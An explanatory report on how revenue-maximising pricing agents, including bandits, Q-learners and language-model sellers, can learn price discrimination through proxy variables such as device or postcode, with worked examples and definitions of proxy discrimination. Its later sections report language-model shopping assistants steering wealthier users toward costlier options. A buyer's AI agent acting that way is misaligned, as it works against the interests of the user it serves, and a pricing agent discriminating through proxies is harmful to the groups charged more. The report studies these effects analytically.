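# Proxy variables and learned price discrimination in pricing agents

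## Price discrimination and pricing agents

Price discrimination is charging customers different prices for the same product when the cost of serving them does not explain the gap. Haggling in markets and cheaper cinema tickets for students are long-standing examples. Many sellers now leave pricing to a pricing agent, which is software that sets prices and adjusts them based on the resulting sales. Suppose an online shop runs an agent solely to maximise revenue and gives it each shopper's phone model and postcode. The agent has no data on race or income, but phone model and postcode correlate with both, so it could come to charge one group more than another without anyone having asked it to.

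Theory and simulation can help show whether pricing agents could learn to discriminate through proxy variables, while audits of real prices can help show whether agents in real shops do. Sellers' descriptions of their own systems are also useful, but sellers have a stake in how those systems are seen. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, acknowledged in its draft *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that the extent to which businesses use personal data to set prices is not yet well understood.

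### The three degrees

Willingness to pay is the most a customer would pay for a product. A seller who knew this figure for everyone could charge each customer that amount, which economists call first-degree price discrimination. If Ana would pay up to $90 for a pair of headphones and Ben up to $60, the seller would charge Ana $90 and Ben $60. Sellers rarely if ever know these figures that well, so *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) treats this case as a benchmark for judging other schemes.

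Second-degree price discrimination ties the price to the quantity. Cinema popcorn, for example, costs less per gram in the large box. The cinema needs no information about individual customers, because they sort themselves by choosing a box. Third-degree price discrimination sets different prices for different groups, as with student tickets. The seller only needs to know which group a customer belongs to.

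Online shops can move group pricing much closer to individual pricing. A student card divides customers into only two groups, but a website can combine the neighbourhood inferred from an IP address, the make of the device, past purchases and the site the shopper came from. Each added fact makes the groups smaller and their members more alike, so the shop can set a group's price closer to what each member would pay. The pricing agent treats customers in the same group, or segment, alike because their data are similar. Spivack (2026), in *The Price is Right*, a guide for retailers from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of new parents with incomes above $80,000 who buy groceries online at least once a month.

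A seller can price discriminate only under three conditions. It needs enough market power to keep its price above the cost of supplying one more unit, because otherwise a rival will undercut it. It needs some way to tell customers apart. And resale has to be difficult, or the people who get the low price will buy for everyone else. An airline on a route with few competitors meets all three conditions, since it asks for a name and nobody else can use the ticket. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think online sellers often meet them. The FTC puts more weight on competition, which it expects to limit pricing power in the great majority of cases.

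### Four reasons why two shoppers pay different prices

Arguments about pricing software often conflate practices that have little in common. Price discrimination is most often confused with dynamic pricing, where prices change over time with supply and demand but are the same for everyone at a given moment. For example, an airline raises its fares as a plane fills up. A customer who looks at a flight on Monday may find it more expensive on Wednesday because more seats have sold, or because the airline has recognised a returning visitor who is probably serious about buying and raised the price for that visitor alone. The customer sees the same price increase in both cases.

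The second possible explanation is personalised pricing, which sets a price from data about the individual customer. Critics and some lawmakers call it "surveillance pricing". When the FTC announced its draft, it used a narrower definition that covers only prices based on what a company believes the customer is willing to spend. According to Spivack, personalised pricing mostly takes the form of targeted discounts and loyalty programmes. Customers who don't get the discounts pay more than those who do.

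Knowing that a pricing agent uses location is not enough to tell whether it is responding to supply and demand or estimating what a customer would pay. A ride-hailing fare can differ between two adjoining neighbourhoods because one has more waiting passengers and fewer drivers, which the FTC counts as ordinary supply and demand. But a postcode can also help predict how much the person living there would pay.

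Lenders charge more to borrowers who are more likely to default, and insurers charge more to drivers who are more likely to crash. These prices are often highly individual, but to the extent that the differences reflect the expected cost of serving each customer, they are not price discrimination. An insurer that also raised premiums for customers who seldom shop around would be combining cost-based pricing with price discrimination.

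Finally, a seller may vary prices at random to find out how people respond. In an early and much-criticised episode, Amazon customers who deleted their cookies saw the prices of DVDs fall, which made it look as if the company was charging existing customers more. Amazon said it had been testing different prices and had not adjusted them to customers' demographic profiles, and it refunded those affected. Two shoppers comparing prices could not have verified this, because telling random prices from personalised ones requires enough cases to see whether the same kind of person keeps getting the higher prices.

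### Inputs, price and reward

By 2015, algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of Amazon's 1,600 top products, according to an estimate cited in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025). One can describe any pricing agent by the inputs it receives, the price it chooses and the reward it gets.

Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, document a real one in unusual detail. They worked with a large US home-decor retailer that emails a coupon to its customers every day, for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off the whole order. The inputs include the customer's join date and shopping channel, visits to the website, activity in the shopping cart, which emails the customer opened, and the history of past coupons and purchases. From old records the software estimates q(x, v), the probability that a customer with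 data x will buy when offered discount v. It then sends each customer the discount that makes

(1 − λv) × q(x, v)

as large as possible. When λ is 1, this is the expected revenue per dollar of list price. An employee adjusts λ daily, raising it when the budget for discounts is tight.

Suppose a customer buys with probability 4.0% at 10% off and 4.2% at 20% off. As a share of the list price, expected revenue is 0.9 × 0.040 = 0.036 with the small coupon and 0.8 × 0.042 ≈ 0.034 with the large one, so this customer gets the small coupon. Another customer buys with probability 1.0% at 10% off and 1.5% at 20% off. Expected revenue is then 0.009 with the small coupon and 0.012 with the large one, so this customer gets the large coupon. The formula contains no instruction to discriminate, but the first customer pays more because the larger discount barely raises his estimated probability of buying.

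Baek and colleagues report the same pattern from the live system, which sent small discounts to likely buyers and larger ones to people who needed more persuading. The best offers tended to go to customers who opened the most emails. In a trial in May and June 2024, more than 20 million customers were split at random into two halves, and revenue per customer was 4.5% higher under this system than under the retailer's previous method, which grouped customers into rough clusters. A randomised comparison of that size is good evidence that finer price discrimination paid off for this retailer. Outsiders would struggle to notice it, since everyone sees the same price on the website and the discounts arrive by email.

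An agent can also learn prices without distinguishing between people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system at Alibaba that set daily prices for thousands of products on Tmall, the company's Chinese retail platform. Its inputs described each product's price, discounts, sales, number of page visitors, and how it compared with similar goods. Every customer got the same price at the same moment because, according to Liu and colleagues, showing different customers different prices at once was illegal. An agent's ability to discriminate depends first on the inputs people give it and the prices they let it set.

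### Bandits and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that brought the most reward. Its simplest form for pricing is the contextual bandit. For each customer, the program receives some features of the customer or the sale, picks a price, and gets an immediate reward, such as the money from the sale, or nothing if the customer doesn't buy. It learns only how the customer responded to the price it charged. If a shopper buys at $80, the seller can infer that she would also have bought at $70, but not whether she would have paid $100.

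A bandit treats each sale as separate from the next. Full reinforcement learning adds a state, which describes the situation that the agent's past choices have helped create, and aims to maximize total reward over time. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reinforcement learning reduces to a bandit when today's action has no effect on tomorrow's state. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each price in each state.

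Baek and colleagues studied a small group of customers who had been getting random discount coupons every day, and found that those who had recently received a very good offer were less likely to buy afterwards. A 20% coupon that wins a sale today therefore makes a 12% coupon tomorrow look poor. Their deployed system takes past coupons as inputs but maximises only the next day's revenue, which makes it close to a bandit. They also worked out the best long-run policy for a customer who remembers the best offer of the last few days, and found that it runs in cycles. With a three-day memory, the best policy for some patterns of demand repeats a sequence of 15% off for three days, 12% off for three days, and 20% off for one. The smaller discounts lower the customer's expectations before the 20% offer.

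An agent that looks ahead needs more rounds of training the more its state contains, and Bichler and colleagues note that such methods scale badly for this reason. Alibaba's team first trained its agent on records of prices that human specialists and older rules had set, because bad early prices on live products would have lost money. An agent trained this way starts with whatever pricing patterns those records contain.

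### Why learning means charging some people the "wrong" price

An agent can learn passively, by fitting its estimates to whatever sales come in and always charging the price that looks best. *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (2018) describes this as the usual approach and reports that an actively experimenting algorithm earned more on a large e-commerce site. Economists have known about the weakness of passive learning since Rothschild's 1974 work. If an agent estimates that the best price is $50 when it is actually $70, it charges $50 and sales come in about as expected. The data never contradict the estimate, so the agent can keep charging $50 indefinitely.

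The remedy is exploration, which means trying prices that do not look best yet in order to learn how customers respond. An agent that explores is in effect running randomised price tests all the time, so two shoppers with identical data can get different offers on the same afternoon. Rawat describes a simple version in a hotel-pricing system that ran in five Shanghai hotels in 2015. Its agent chose the average discount across booking channels. Nine times in ten it took the discount with the best record so far, and otherwise it picked one at random, never more than one step away from the best. Other methods add a bonus to the estimated value of prices that have been tried only a few times, and shrink the bonus as evidence accumulates.

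Prices far from the best one teach the seller the most about demand but lose the most revenue. For a seller who knows nothing about demand in advance, the unavoidable worst-case loss grows with the square root of the number of customers, which Rawat translates as roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue after the first 10,000. Data about each sale can reduce this loss. If willingness to pay is a weighted sum of recorded features plus random noise whose shape the seller knows, ordinary variation between sales provides much of the information that the seller would otherwise get by experimenting with prices, and the loss grows far more slowly. If the shape of the noise is unknown, the loss again grows with the square root of the number of customers. A seller therefore has a reason to collect features besides charging by willingness to pay, since under the right conditions they reduce the revenue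 lost while learning about demand.

Exploration can also vary between buyers. *SALE* (2026), a method for pricing when buyers may misreport their data to get a lower price, computes a separate range of trial prices for each buyer from her verified features. One buyer's price may be drawn at random from a wide range and another's from a narrow one. A longer exploration stage gives the seller better estimates but means more periods of randomised prices.

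A seller may experiment a great deal without learning the true demand for its product. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) studies a seller who plans ahead and experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile. In its pricing example, the seller fails with probability one to learn the true demand curve. The theorem covers one seller and one demand curve. If something similar holds for an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each segment, a price gap between two segments could outlast any real difference in what their members would pay.

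### Leaving out the protected attribute

The law forbids certain differences in treatment based on protected attributes such as race or sex. The obvious precaution for a seller is blinding, which means leaving these attributes out of the pricing agent's inputs. Blinding takes little effort, and an auditor can verify it by reading the list of inputs. It also fits an intuitive idea of discrimination, because if the agent never receives a customer's race, two customers who differ only in race have the same data and will get the same price, apart from random variation caused by the agent's exploration.

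Customers who differ in race or income usually differ in other recorded ways too. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another one, and a postcode can be a proxy for many traits. In 2012 researchers found that the office-supply chain Staples charged lower prices online to visitors who were within about 20 miles of a competitor's shop. This made commercial sense because few people will drive an hour to save a few dollars on printer paper. But customers on lower incomes paid more on average, which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe as an unintended by-product of where rival shops happened to be. Removing income from the inputs would not have helped, because the prices depended on distance to a competitor. The same mechanism can apply to traits other than income, and a pricing agent that learns from sales can find such variables without anyone choosing them.

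## How an agent rewarded for revenue learns to use a proxy

A pricing agent can find on its own a proxy like the one at Staples only if it is rewarded for revenue and has access to a feature that is more common in one group than in another. A small worked example shows the few other conditions required.

### The best price without group data

Let x stand for the features that the agent receives about a customer, such as the device, and let a stand for the customer's group, which blinding keeps out of the inputs. Ignore costs. If the agent quotes a price p to customers with features x, its average revenue from each of them is

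p × P(sale | p, x)

where P(sale | p, x) is the share of those customers who buy at that price. Customers with the same features can belong to different groups, so this share is an average over the groups. Each group counts in proportion to how common it is among customers with those features:

P(sale | p, x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(sale | p, x, a)

The best price is the p that makes p times this sum as large as possible. The group still affects this price through the weight P(a | x), even though the agent never receives it. If the features carry no information about the group, both groups face the same spread of prices. If the features identify the group perfectly, the agent charges the same prices as one that is given the group. Most features fall in between, so a blinded agent prices by group membership to the extent that x predicts it.

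Suppose a seller with no costs can charge $6 or $10 and has two equally large groups of customers, H and L. In group H, 80% of customers would pay up to $10 and the rest up to $6. In group L, 20% would pay up to $10 and the rest up to $6. A device, M, is owned by 80% of group H and 20% of group L. Within each group, people who own M are as likely to be willing to pay $10 as people who don't, so owning M predicts willingness to pay only because M is more common in H.

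Everyone buys at $6, so charging $10 earns more than charging $6 only if over 60% of customers would accept it. Across the whole market half would, so the best single price is $6. Among M owners, 80% belong to H, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% would pay $10, and charging them that price earns $6.80 each on average. Only 32% of everyone else would pay $10, which would earn $3.20 each on average, so the agent charges them $6.

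| How the seller prices | Revenue per customer | Average quote to H | Average quote to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| By device | $6.40 | $9.20 | $6.80 |
| By group | $7.00 | $10.00 | $6.00 |

The agent that prices by device has no group data, yet it quotes group H $2.40 more on average, which is 60% of the gap that open pricing by group would produce.

The agent in the example never works out who belongs to which group. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes machine-learning models as effectively reconstructing a forbidden attribute through neutral features, which can suggest a hidden step of that kind. The agent needs only the 68% and the 32%, which it can read off its sales, and it never uses the 80%. It would set the same prices if group made no difference to demand and the device itself did,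 with 68% of M owners and 32% of other people willing to pay $10 whichever group they belonged to. Group H would still get an average quote of $9.20 and group L $6.80. Nobody could use sales records that list only device, price and outcome to tell the two cases apart.

### Eight customers

The calculation above takes the shares as known, whereas an agent has to learn them. Q-learning, the method from the previous section that keeps a running estimate of what each price earns in each state, changes its estimate after every customer:

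Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

In this formula, s is the state, p is the price the agent charged, r is the revenue it received and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future revenue counts. The last term is the estimated value of the best price in the next state. In the example, the price for one customer has no effect on who comes next, so δ can be zero. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is nine tenths of the old one plus a tenth of whatever the customer paid.

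All four estimates (two devices, two prices) start at 6, the amount the single price earned. The agent usually charges the price with the higher estimate and sometimes explores.

| Customer | Device | Price | Result | New estimate for that device and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | $10 | buys | 6.40 |
| 2 | other | $10 | leaves | 5.40 |
| 3 | M | $10 | buys | 6.76 |
| 4 | other | $6 | buys | 6.00 |
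| 5 | M | $10 | leaves | 6.08 |
| 6 | other | $10 (exploring) | buys | 5.86 |
| 7 | M | $10 | buys | 6.48 |
| 8 | other | $10 (exploring) | leaves | 5.27 |

After eight customers, the agent charges M owners $10 and everyone else $6. With more customers, its estimates for $10 drift towards 6.80 for M owners and 3.20 for everyone else, but they never settle completely. With α at 0.1, the estimate for M owners typically swings by about a dollar on either side of 6.80, so a run of refusals sometimes pushes it below 6 and the agent goes back to charging M owners $6 for a while. Setting α to 0.01 reduces the swing to about 33 cents but makes learning roughly ten times slower.

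### A simulated agent that learned to discriminate

*Price Discrimination with Inequity-Averse Consumers* (Buchali, 2021) simulates this kind of learner as a monopolist with no costs, two groups of customers and 11 possible prices from 0 to 1. Demand falls smoothly as the price rises. Half of group 1 would accept a price of about 0.77, and half of group 2 would accept about 0.29. The agent sets a price for each group in turn, with α at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, and its state is the last price it charged the other group. It picks every price at random at first, but does so only about 1% of the time by the end of 100,000 rounds. Buchali repeated the run 100 times.

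Over the last 1,000 rounds, the agent charged group 1 an average of 0.636 and group 2 an average of 0.204. The calculated ideal prices were 0.656 and 0.228, which the agent could not match exactly because it could only set prices in steps of 0.1. Its revenue from the two groups together was 0.742. With the same demand curves, the best single price on the grid, 0.6, would have brought in about 0.59, since hardly anyone in group 2 would have bought.

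In a second run, customers disliked unequal prices and became less likely to buy as the gap widened. The average price for group 1 fell to 0.599, the price for group 2 stayed at 0.204, and revenue barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.740. Buchali interprets this as the agent learning to be fairer while still maximising revenue. But the price gap shrank by less than a tenth. The dislike she built in was mild, lowering acceptance at the final prices from about 80% to 78% in group 2 and barely changing it in group 1. A stronger dislike would presumably have changed the prices more.

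Her agent also received the groups as labels. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a revenue-driven learner will find different prices for segments it can tell apart, but it doesn't show how the learner comes to tell them apart without labels. The device example gives a theoretical explanation of how this could happen.

### What has to hold

The argument has five premises:

- The groups differ in demand.
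- Some feature predicts the group.
- The agent explores enough to find the difference.
- It can represent the difference.
- Competition and resale don't erase the gain.

Each of them can fail, and the example shows what happens to the prices when it does.

The difference in demand has to be large enough to change the best price. If 55% of H and 45% of L would pay $10, $6 is still the best price for both, and no price gap appears even when the agent can see the group. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) assumes a large enough difference in its model, where two groups cost the same to serve but one values the product more and reacts less to price. In lending, that group may be the poorer one. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2022) gives the example of a borrower who has just lost a job and accepts an uncompetitive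 interest rate for fear of getting no other offer. An agent that records only acceptances would treat that desperation as high willingness to pay.

A feature that predicts the group only weakly may not affect prices on its own. In the example, charging $10 earns more than charging $6 only if more than two thirds of the customers with a given feature belong to H. A feature that 60% of H and 40% of L share doesn't reach that level, so the agent charges everyone $6. But if there are two such features, independent of each other within each group, 69% of the customers who have both belong to H and 62% would pay $10. The agent therefore charges those customers $10 and everyone else $6, and the average quote is $7.44 for H and $6.64 for L. Someone who checked the features one at a time would miss this difference.

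*Private Again* (2026) argues that retailers would have nothing left to use as a proxy if people shopped through AI agents that withheld the buyer's location, purchase history and inferred demographics. It also quotes the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who say that hiding an attribute from a sophisticated model fails because the model will use any data that even partly stands in for it. Their point also weakens the paper's conclusion, because a shopping agent still has to communicate with the seller, and its messages could contain such data.

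Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much such a conversation reveals about what a customer would pay. They gave a language model a description of a customer that included no dollar figure, for example a graduate student on a tight budget, and had it shop for headphones with a seller agent. Another copy of the model read the transcript and estimated the most the customer would pay. Across six customer types, meant to represent limits from $50 to $500, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended limit. It still rose by $0.93 after the researchers removed all mentions of occupation, lifestyle and money from the transcript. When they instead gave the shopping agent only a dollar limit and told it to keep the limit secret, the estimate rose by $0.21. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played all the roles, and the researchers wrote the customer types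 themselves, so real conversations may reveal less. Still, this suggests that a customer's style of shopping could serve as a proxy, as the device does in the example.

Without exploration, the gap in the example would not last. Everyone buys at $6, so the agent can't learn from a sale at that price who would have paid $10. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) studies a seller with the same problem, who must risk a high price on an early buyer to learn anything useful for pricing a later one. An agent that never explores will eventually get a chance run of refusals from M owners, drop its estimate for $10 below 6, and never find out that the refusals were bad luck. If it instead overrates $10, it keeps charging that price, and further refusals correct the estimate. Two segments with identical demand can have their runs of refusals at different times, and they pay different prices from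 the first segment's run until the second's. Rawat warns that reinforcement learners can settle on poor choices without any sign that something is wrong.

An agent also needs a way to represent the difference. If it keeps a single estimate for each price and ignores the device, it will charge everyone $6. If it tracks two weak features separately but not their combination, it will miss the customers who have both. The range of allowed prices matters too. With a ceiling below $8.82, selling to 68% of M owners would bring in less than $6 per owner, and the gap would vanish. Newer software is removing some of these limits. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) describes an agent that prices publishers' content for AI companies, using a language model to find features in unstructured text that matter for the price. The paper predicts that the approach will spread to other markets. In a shop,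 the text could be a customer's messages or reviews, which nobody had listed as inputs.

Competition and resale can also make the higher price less profitable. Suppose a rival sells the same product for $6. If more than about 12% of the M owners who would have paid $10 go to the rival instead, the seller does better by charging M owners $6 as well. Resale hurts the seller less, because the seller still receives $6 from the reseller. The seller would do better with the lower price only if more than about 29% of those customers bought from resellers. Buchali notes that perfect competition would rule out price discrimination, but that search costs, lock-in and transport costs keep real markets from being perfectly competitive. It is harder to say what happens when the rival also runs a learning agent.

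Customers can also punish a seller later by buying less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) compares two field experiments. Dubé and Misra estimated that personalised prices raise expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Anderson and Simester found that customers who had recently paid more for an item placed 14.8% fewer orders over 28 months if they saw it discounted more deeply. The studies covered different markets, so one percentage can't be subtracted from the other. But a bandit's reward covers only the current sale, so it leaves out any orders the price loses over the following two years. Such an agent could keep price discriminating after the practice had stopped being profitable.

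### Small groups, old prices and customers in disguise

So far, only bad luck and too little exploration could keep the agent from learning the revenue-maximising prices. Learning from real data adds other distortions, which tend to affect some groups more than others.

Small groups generate little data. In the example, the agent needs about 136 M owners to have seen the $10 price before it can tell $6.80 from $6.00 with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors). If half of all customers own M and the agent tries $10 on one owner in ten, it needs around 2,700 visitors. If only one customer in a hundred owns M, it needs around 136,000. Until then, the price for the rarer device depends heavily on chance and on the agent's initial estimates.

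The agent can also overlook a small group inside a larger segment. Suppose 5% of M owners belong to a third group, in which only one person in five would pay $10. The sale rate among all M owners drops only from 68% to about 66%, so the agent still charges $10 and four in five members of the small group go without the product. Pricing them separately would earn the seller an extra 20 cents per M owner, if some feature identified them and the agent had enough data to detect the difference. Methods for large numbers of features often make such groups harder to detect. *SALE*, for instance, assumes that only a few of the hundreds or thousands of possible features affect what a buyer will pay, and its estimator is built to drop the rest, so it can easily drop a feature that matters only to a small group.

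In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past prices and outcomes and cannot try new prices. Khraishi and Okhrati used this method to price car loans. Their agent sets an interest rate based on the applicant's credit score, the size and length of the loan, competitors' rates, the type of car, the US state and several other features. Its reward is the chance that the applicant accepts multiplied by the expected profit after defaults. This reward combines two factors that the previous section kept apart, because it accounts for the cost of serving the borrower and also rewards charging more to people who are less likely to walk away.

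Lenders have historically varied their prices little, so their logs contain almost no information about what would have happened at other rates, and ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of prices it has never seen. Khraishi and Okhrati therefore used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of prices that the log does not contain for similar customers and raises the estimated value of prices that it does. The method learned an effective policy on both real and synthetic loan data without any live price tests.

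This caution makes sense for the lender, but it can preserve an old price gap. Suppose an earlier rule always charged M owners $10, although only half of them would pay it. The best price for them is $6, which would earn $6 per owner instead of an average of $5. The log contains no M owner who was offered $6, so the method lowers its revenue estimate for that price, and if the estimate falls below $5, the agent will keep charging $10. Old prices can also mislead the agent because, as Rawat points out, choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. If salespeople used to quote higher prices to customers who seemed keen, the log will show high prices selling well, and an agent could conclude that people with those customers' features don't mind paying more. Khraishi and Okhrati advise care when adding inputs such as income, so that no feature leads to biased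 or unfair prices.

Once M owners realise that they pay $4 more, some will borrow another device. The arithmetic is the same as for resale. When about 29% of the owners who would pay $10 disguise themselves, the agent earns more by charging all M owners $6. Nobody then has a reason to pretend, so the owners return to their usual devices and $10 becomes more profitable again. The price could keep alternating between the two. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) notes that buyers may also misstate their group to get a lower price, even at some cost, when the unfairness is large enough. *SALE* guards against misreporting by setting its trial prices from verified features alone. This protects the learning but gives more weight to features that people can't easily change. If disguise is harder for one group than for another, that group goes on paying the higher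 price.

### Language models as sellers

In 2026 several teams tested language models as sellers that quote each customer a separate price. These models start with associations from their training text, and they can read descriptions of customers that a bandit could not use.

Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, had language models sell packages of car options to simulated buyers. The seller saw the buyer's age band, income band, household stage and intended use for the car, but not the buyer's willingness to pay, and had up to five rounds to negotiate. Across 7,500 negotiations, the models closed more than 99% of deals, but the best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged only $6,749 in profit. A seller making random offers averaged $6,572, and a simple rule that opened at 2.2 times the list price and gradually came down averaged $14,774. The models nearly always closed the deal in the first round,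 so they learned almost nothing about buyers' willingness to pay. A longer, more detailed prompt lowered DeepSeek's profit to $4,143. Lei did not measure whether the models quoted different prices to different age or income bands, and leaves fairness across groups to later work.

Better negotiators discriminate on price without using any customer features. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, each of which played both buyer and seller. The most successful approach was to open far from the other side's likely limit and concede gradually, so that buyers who valued the item more settled earlier and on worse terms. In the example, if no customer holds out for the lower price, a seller who asks $10 and drops to $6 after a refusal would collect $10 from every customer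 willing to pay it. Group H would then pay $9.20 on average and group L $6.80, the same averages that the device produced. This gap does not come from a proxy in the data, so removing inputs would not close it.

Training with rewards did not reliably produce this skill. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller open models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains from trade but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a stronger model then brought the deal rate back up but lowered their share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal. A seller who trains a language model on revenue may therefore get one that concedes too easily or one that bargains hard, depending on how the reward treats a lost sale.

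An agent can also use a returning customer's own record in place of a proxy. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models each chose a product design and a price for each of 24 customers over roughly 80 rounds, against three rule-based rivals. The models learned only whether they had won each sale and what the winning offer was, and they kept notes on every customer. The researchers kept the customers abstract so that the models could not rely on stereotypes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, with a profit of $2,976, while a bandit using Thompson sampling earned $1,426 and beat several of the language models. Even the best model earned less than a third of the profit available with hindsight. Profit depended more on the margin per sale than on the number of sales, so the successful models were those that learned how much each customer would pay.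 If members of one group would generally pay more, prices learned this way would differ between groups even though the agent knew nothing about anyone except past sales.

Buyers may have software of their own, which limits what a seller can gain from a rough proxy. In Xie's model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a fixed share of the product's value, and the buyer's agent requires a fixed share before it accepts. If both shares are 20% and an M owner values the product at $6, the buyer's agent will pay at most $4.80. But the seller's agent estimates the value from the device at $8.72 and asks for $6.98. The deal fails because the agents apply the same rule to different estimates.

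A buyer's own agent can also steer its user towards higher prices. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, asked 13 language models to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for invented users, in about 325,000 trials. Every user chose from the same 200 options at the same prices. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to less wealthy users who made the same request. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 per flight. The experiment did not reward the models for revenue, so they presumably learned to link wealth with expensive options in training. Such a model would already make this link before a seller gave it any sales data.

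The same experiments also tested blinding. When the researchers withheld a user's financial details, the gap in flight prices fell from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. When they withheld employment details instead, the monthly insurance gap for GPT-5.5 grew from $122 to $171, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details it still had. The design of the experiment almost guaranteed that the flight price gap would shrink. Priyanshu and colleagues combined the users' attributes in every possible way, so wealthy users were no more likely than poor ones to have senior jobs or live in rich neighbourhoods, and the remaining attributes could not reveal who was wealthy. Among real customers, jobs and neighbourhoods are correlated with wealth, so withholding the financial details would leave those proxies in place.

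## What makes a price difference proxy discrimination

In the device example, group H gets an average quote of $9.20 and group L gets $6.80, although the agent never receives anyone's group. Whether this difference is proxy discrimination depends on the definition. Some definitions depend only on how the agent uses the device, while others also depend on why M owners will pay more, which cannot be determined from the agent's sales data.

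### Two worlds with the same sales

The same sales can arise in a "group world", where what people will pay depends only on their group, or in a "device world", where it depends only on their device. In both, 80% of group H and 20% of group L own device M.

| Share who would pay $10 | Group world | Device world |
|---|---|---|
| H, owns M | 80% | 68% |
| H, owns another device | 80% | 32% |
| L, owns M | 20% | 68% |
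| L, owns another device | 20% | 32% |
| All M owners | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 32% | 32% |

The agent's records contain only the last two rows, so in both worlds it charges M owners $10 and everyone else $6. Someone who also recorded each customer's group could tell the worlds apart.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys the definitions in use and breaks them down into a few relationships between the proxy, the protected attribute and the decision. The main ones are capacity, which is how well the proxy predicts the attribute, and use, which is whether the proxy affects the decision. Some definitions also require that the groups get different results, or that the proxy is used because it predicts the attribute. Tschantz doesn't think any one definition is correct, and considers the term more apt when more of these relationships hold and when they are stronger.

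### A variable that predicts the group

The loosest definition, the statistical one, requires only that a variable can predict group membership (capacity) and that the program relies on that link (use). Some writers require only capacity. Cathy O'Neil, whom Tschantz quotes, calls zip code a proxy for race because American neighbourhoods are segregated. But a program can have such a variable without using its link to the group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face photographs, from which a program could predict skin colour even if its task never draws on that.

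Both worlds count as proxy discrimination under the statistical definition, because M predicts group H and the agent charges more for it.

Correlation alone is too broad a definition of a proxy, because almost any interesting variable correlates at least weakly with race or sex. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which correlates with race. Under that definition, a program that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia would be using a proxy for race, although the test bears directly on the disease. The correlation also depends on the population. A variable could have no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. For a shop, the relevant population is presumably its own customers, and an advertising campaign can change who they are.

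### A step inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, narrow the definition by examining the program itself. They search it for an intermediate result that predicts the protected attribute and that the attribute predicts in turn. In the strict version, X is a perfect proxy for Z if there are functions f and g such that

Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(X = g(Z)) = 1

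The result must also influence the output, meaning that changing it alone can change the output. Finally, a person has to judge the use inappropriate. Datta and colleagues leave this judgement out of their mathematical definition because the law sometimes excuses a proxy. US law, for example, doesn't treat hairstyle as a proxy for race even when the two are highly correlated.

The prediction has to work in both directions. A one-way test would rule out most machine learning, because with enough inputs a program can predict almost any protected attribute from all of them together. Tschantz illustrates the difference with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals its user's sex, but sex doesn't reveal the locker number, so the number is not a two-way proxy. The locker room is a two-way proxy, so a program that works out the room from the number and then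 acts on it would be using a proxy.

In the example, the agent's pricing program charges $10 if the device is M and $6 otherwise. The device influences the price, and the device and the group each predict the other correctly 80% of the time. The device is therefore not a perfect proxy, but Datta and colleagues also have a relaxed version of their definition that measures the strength of the association. The program and the mix of customers are the same in both worlds, so the mathematical part of the definition must give the same answer for both. Only the human judge could distinguish them, and would need to know about more than the program.

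A learning agent raises a further difficulty because its program keeps changing. Whenever a run of refusals brings the price for M owners back to $6, the device stops affecting the price and the proxy use disappears, but it returns later.

### Changing the device by hand

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by what would happen if someone changed the proxy. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it influences. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences, directly or through others, and that people have decided should not affect the decision. A decision R involves no proxy discrimination based on proxy P if, for every pair of values p and p′,

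Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The expression do(P = p) means that someone sets P to p, overriding whatever normally determines it, rather than selecting people who already have that value. Of the customers who own M, 80% belong to H. But if the shop gave M to everyone, only 50% of M owners would belong to H, because getting a phone doesn't change anyone's group.

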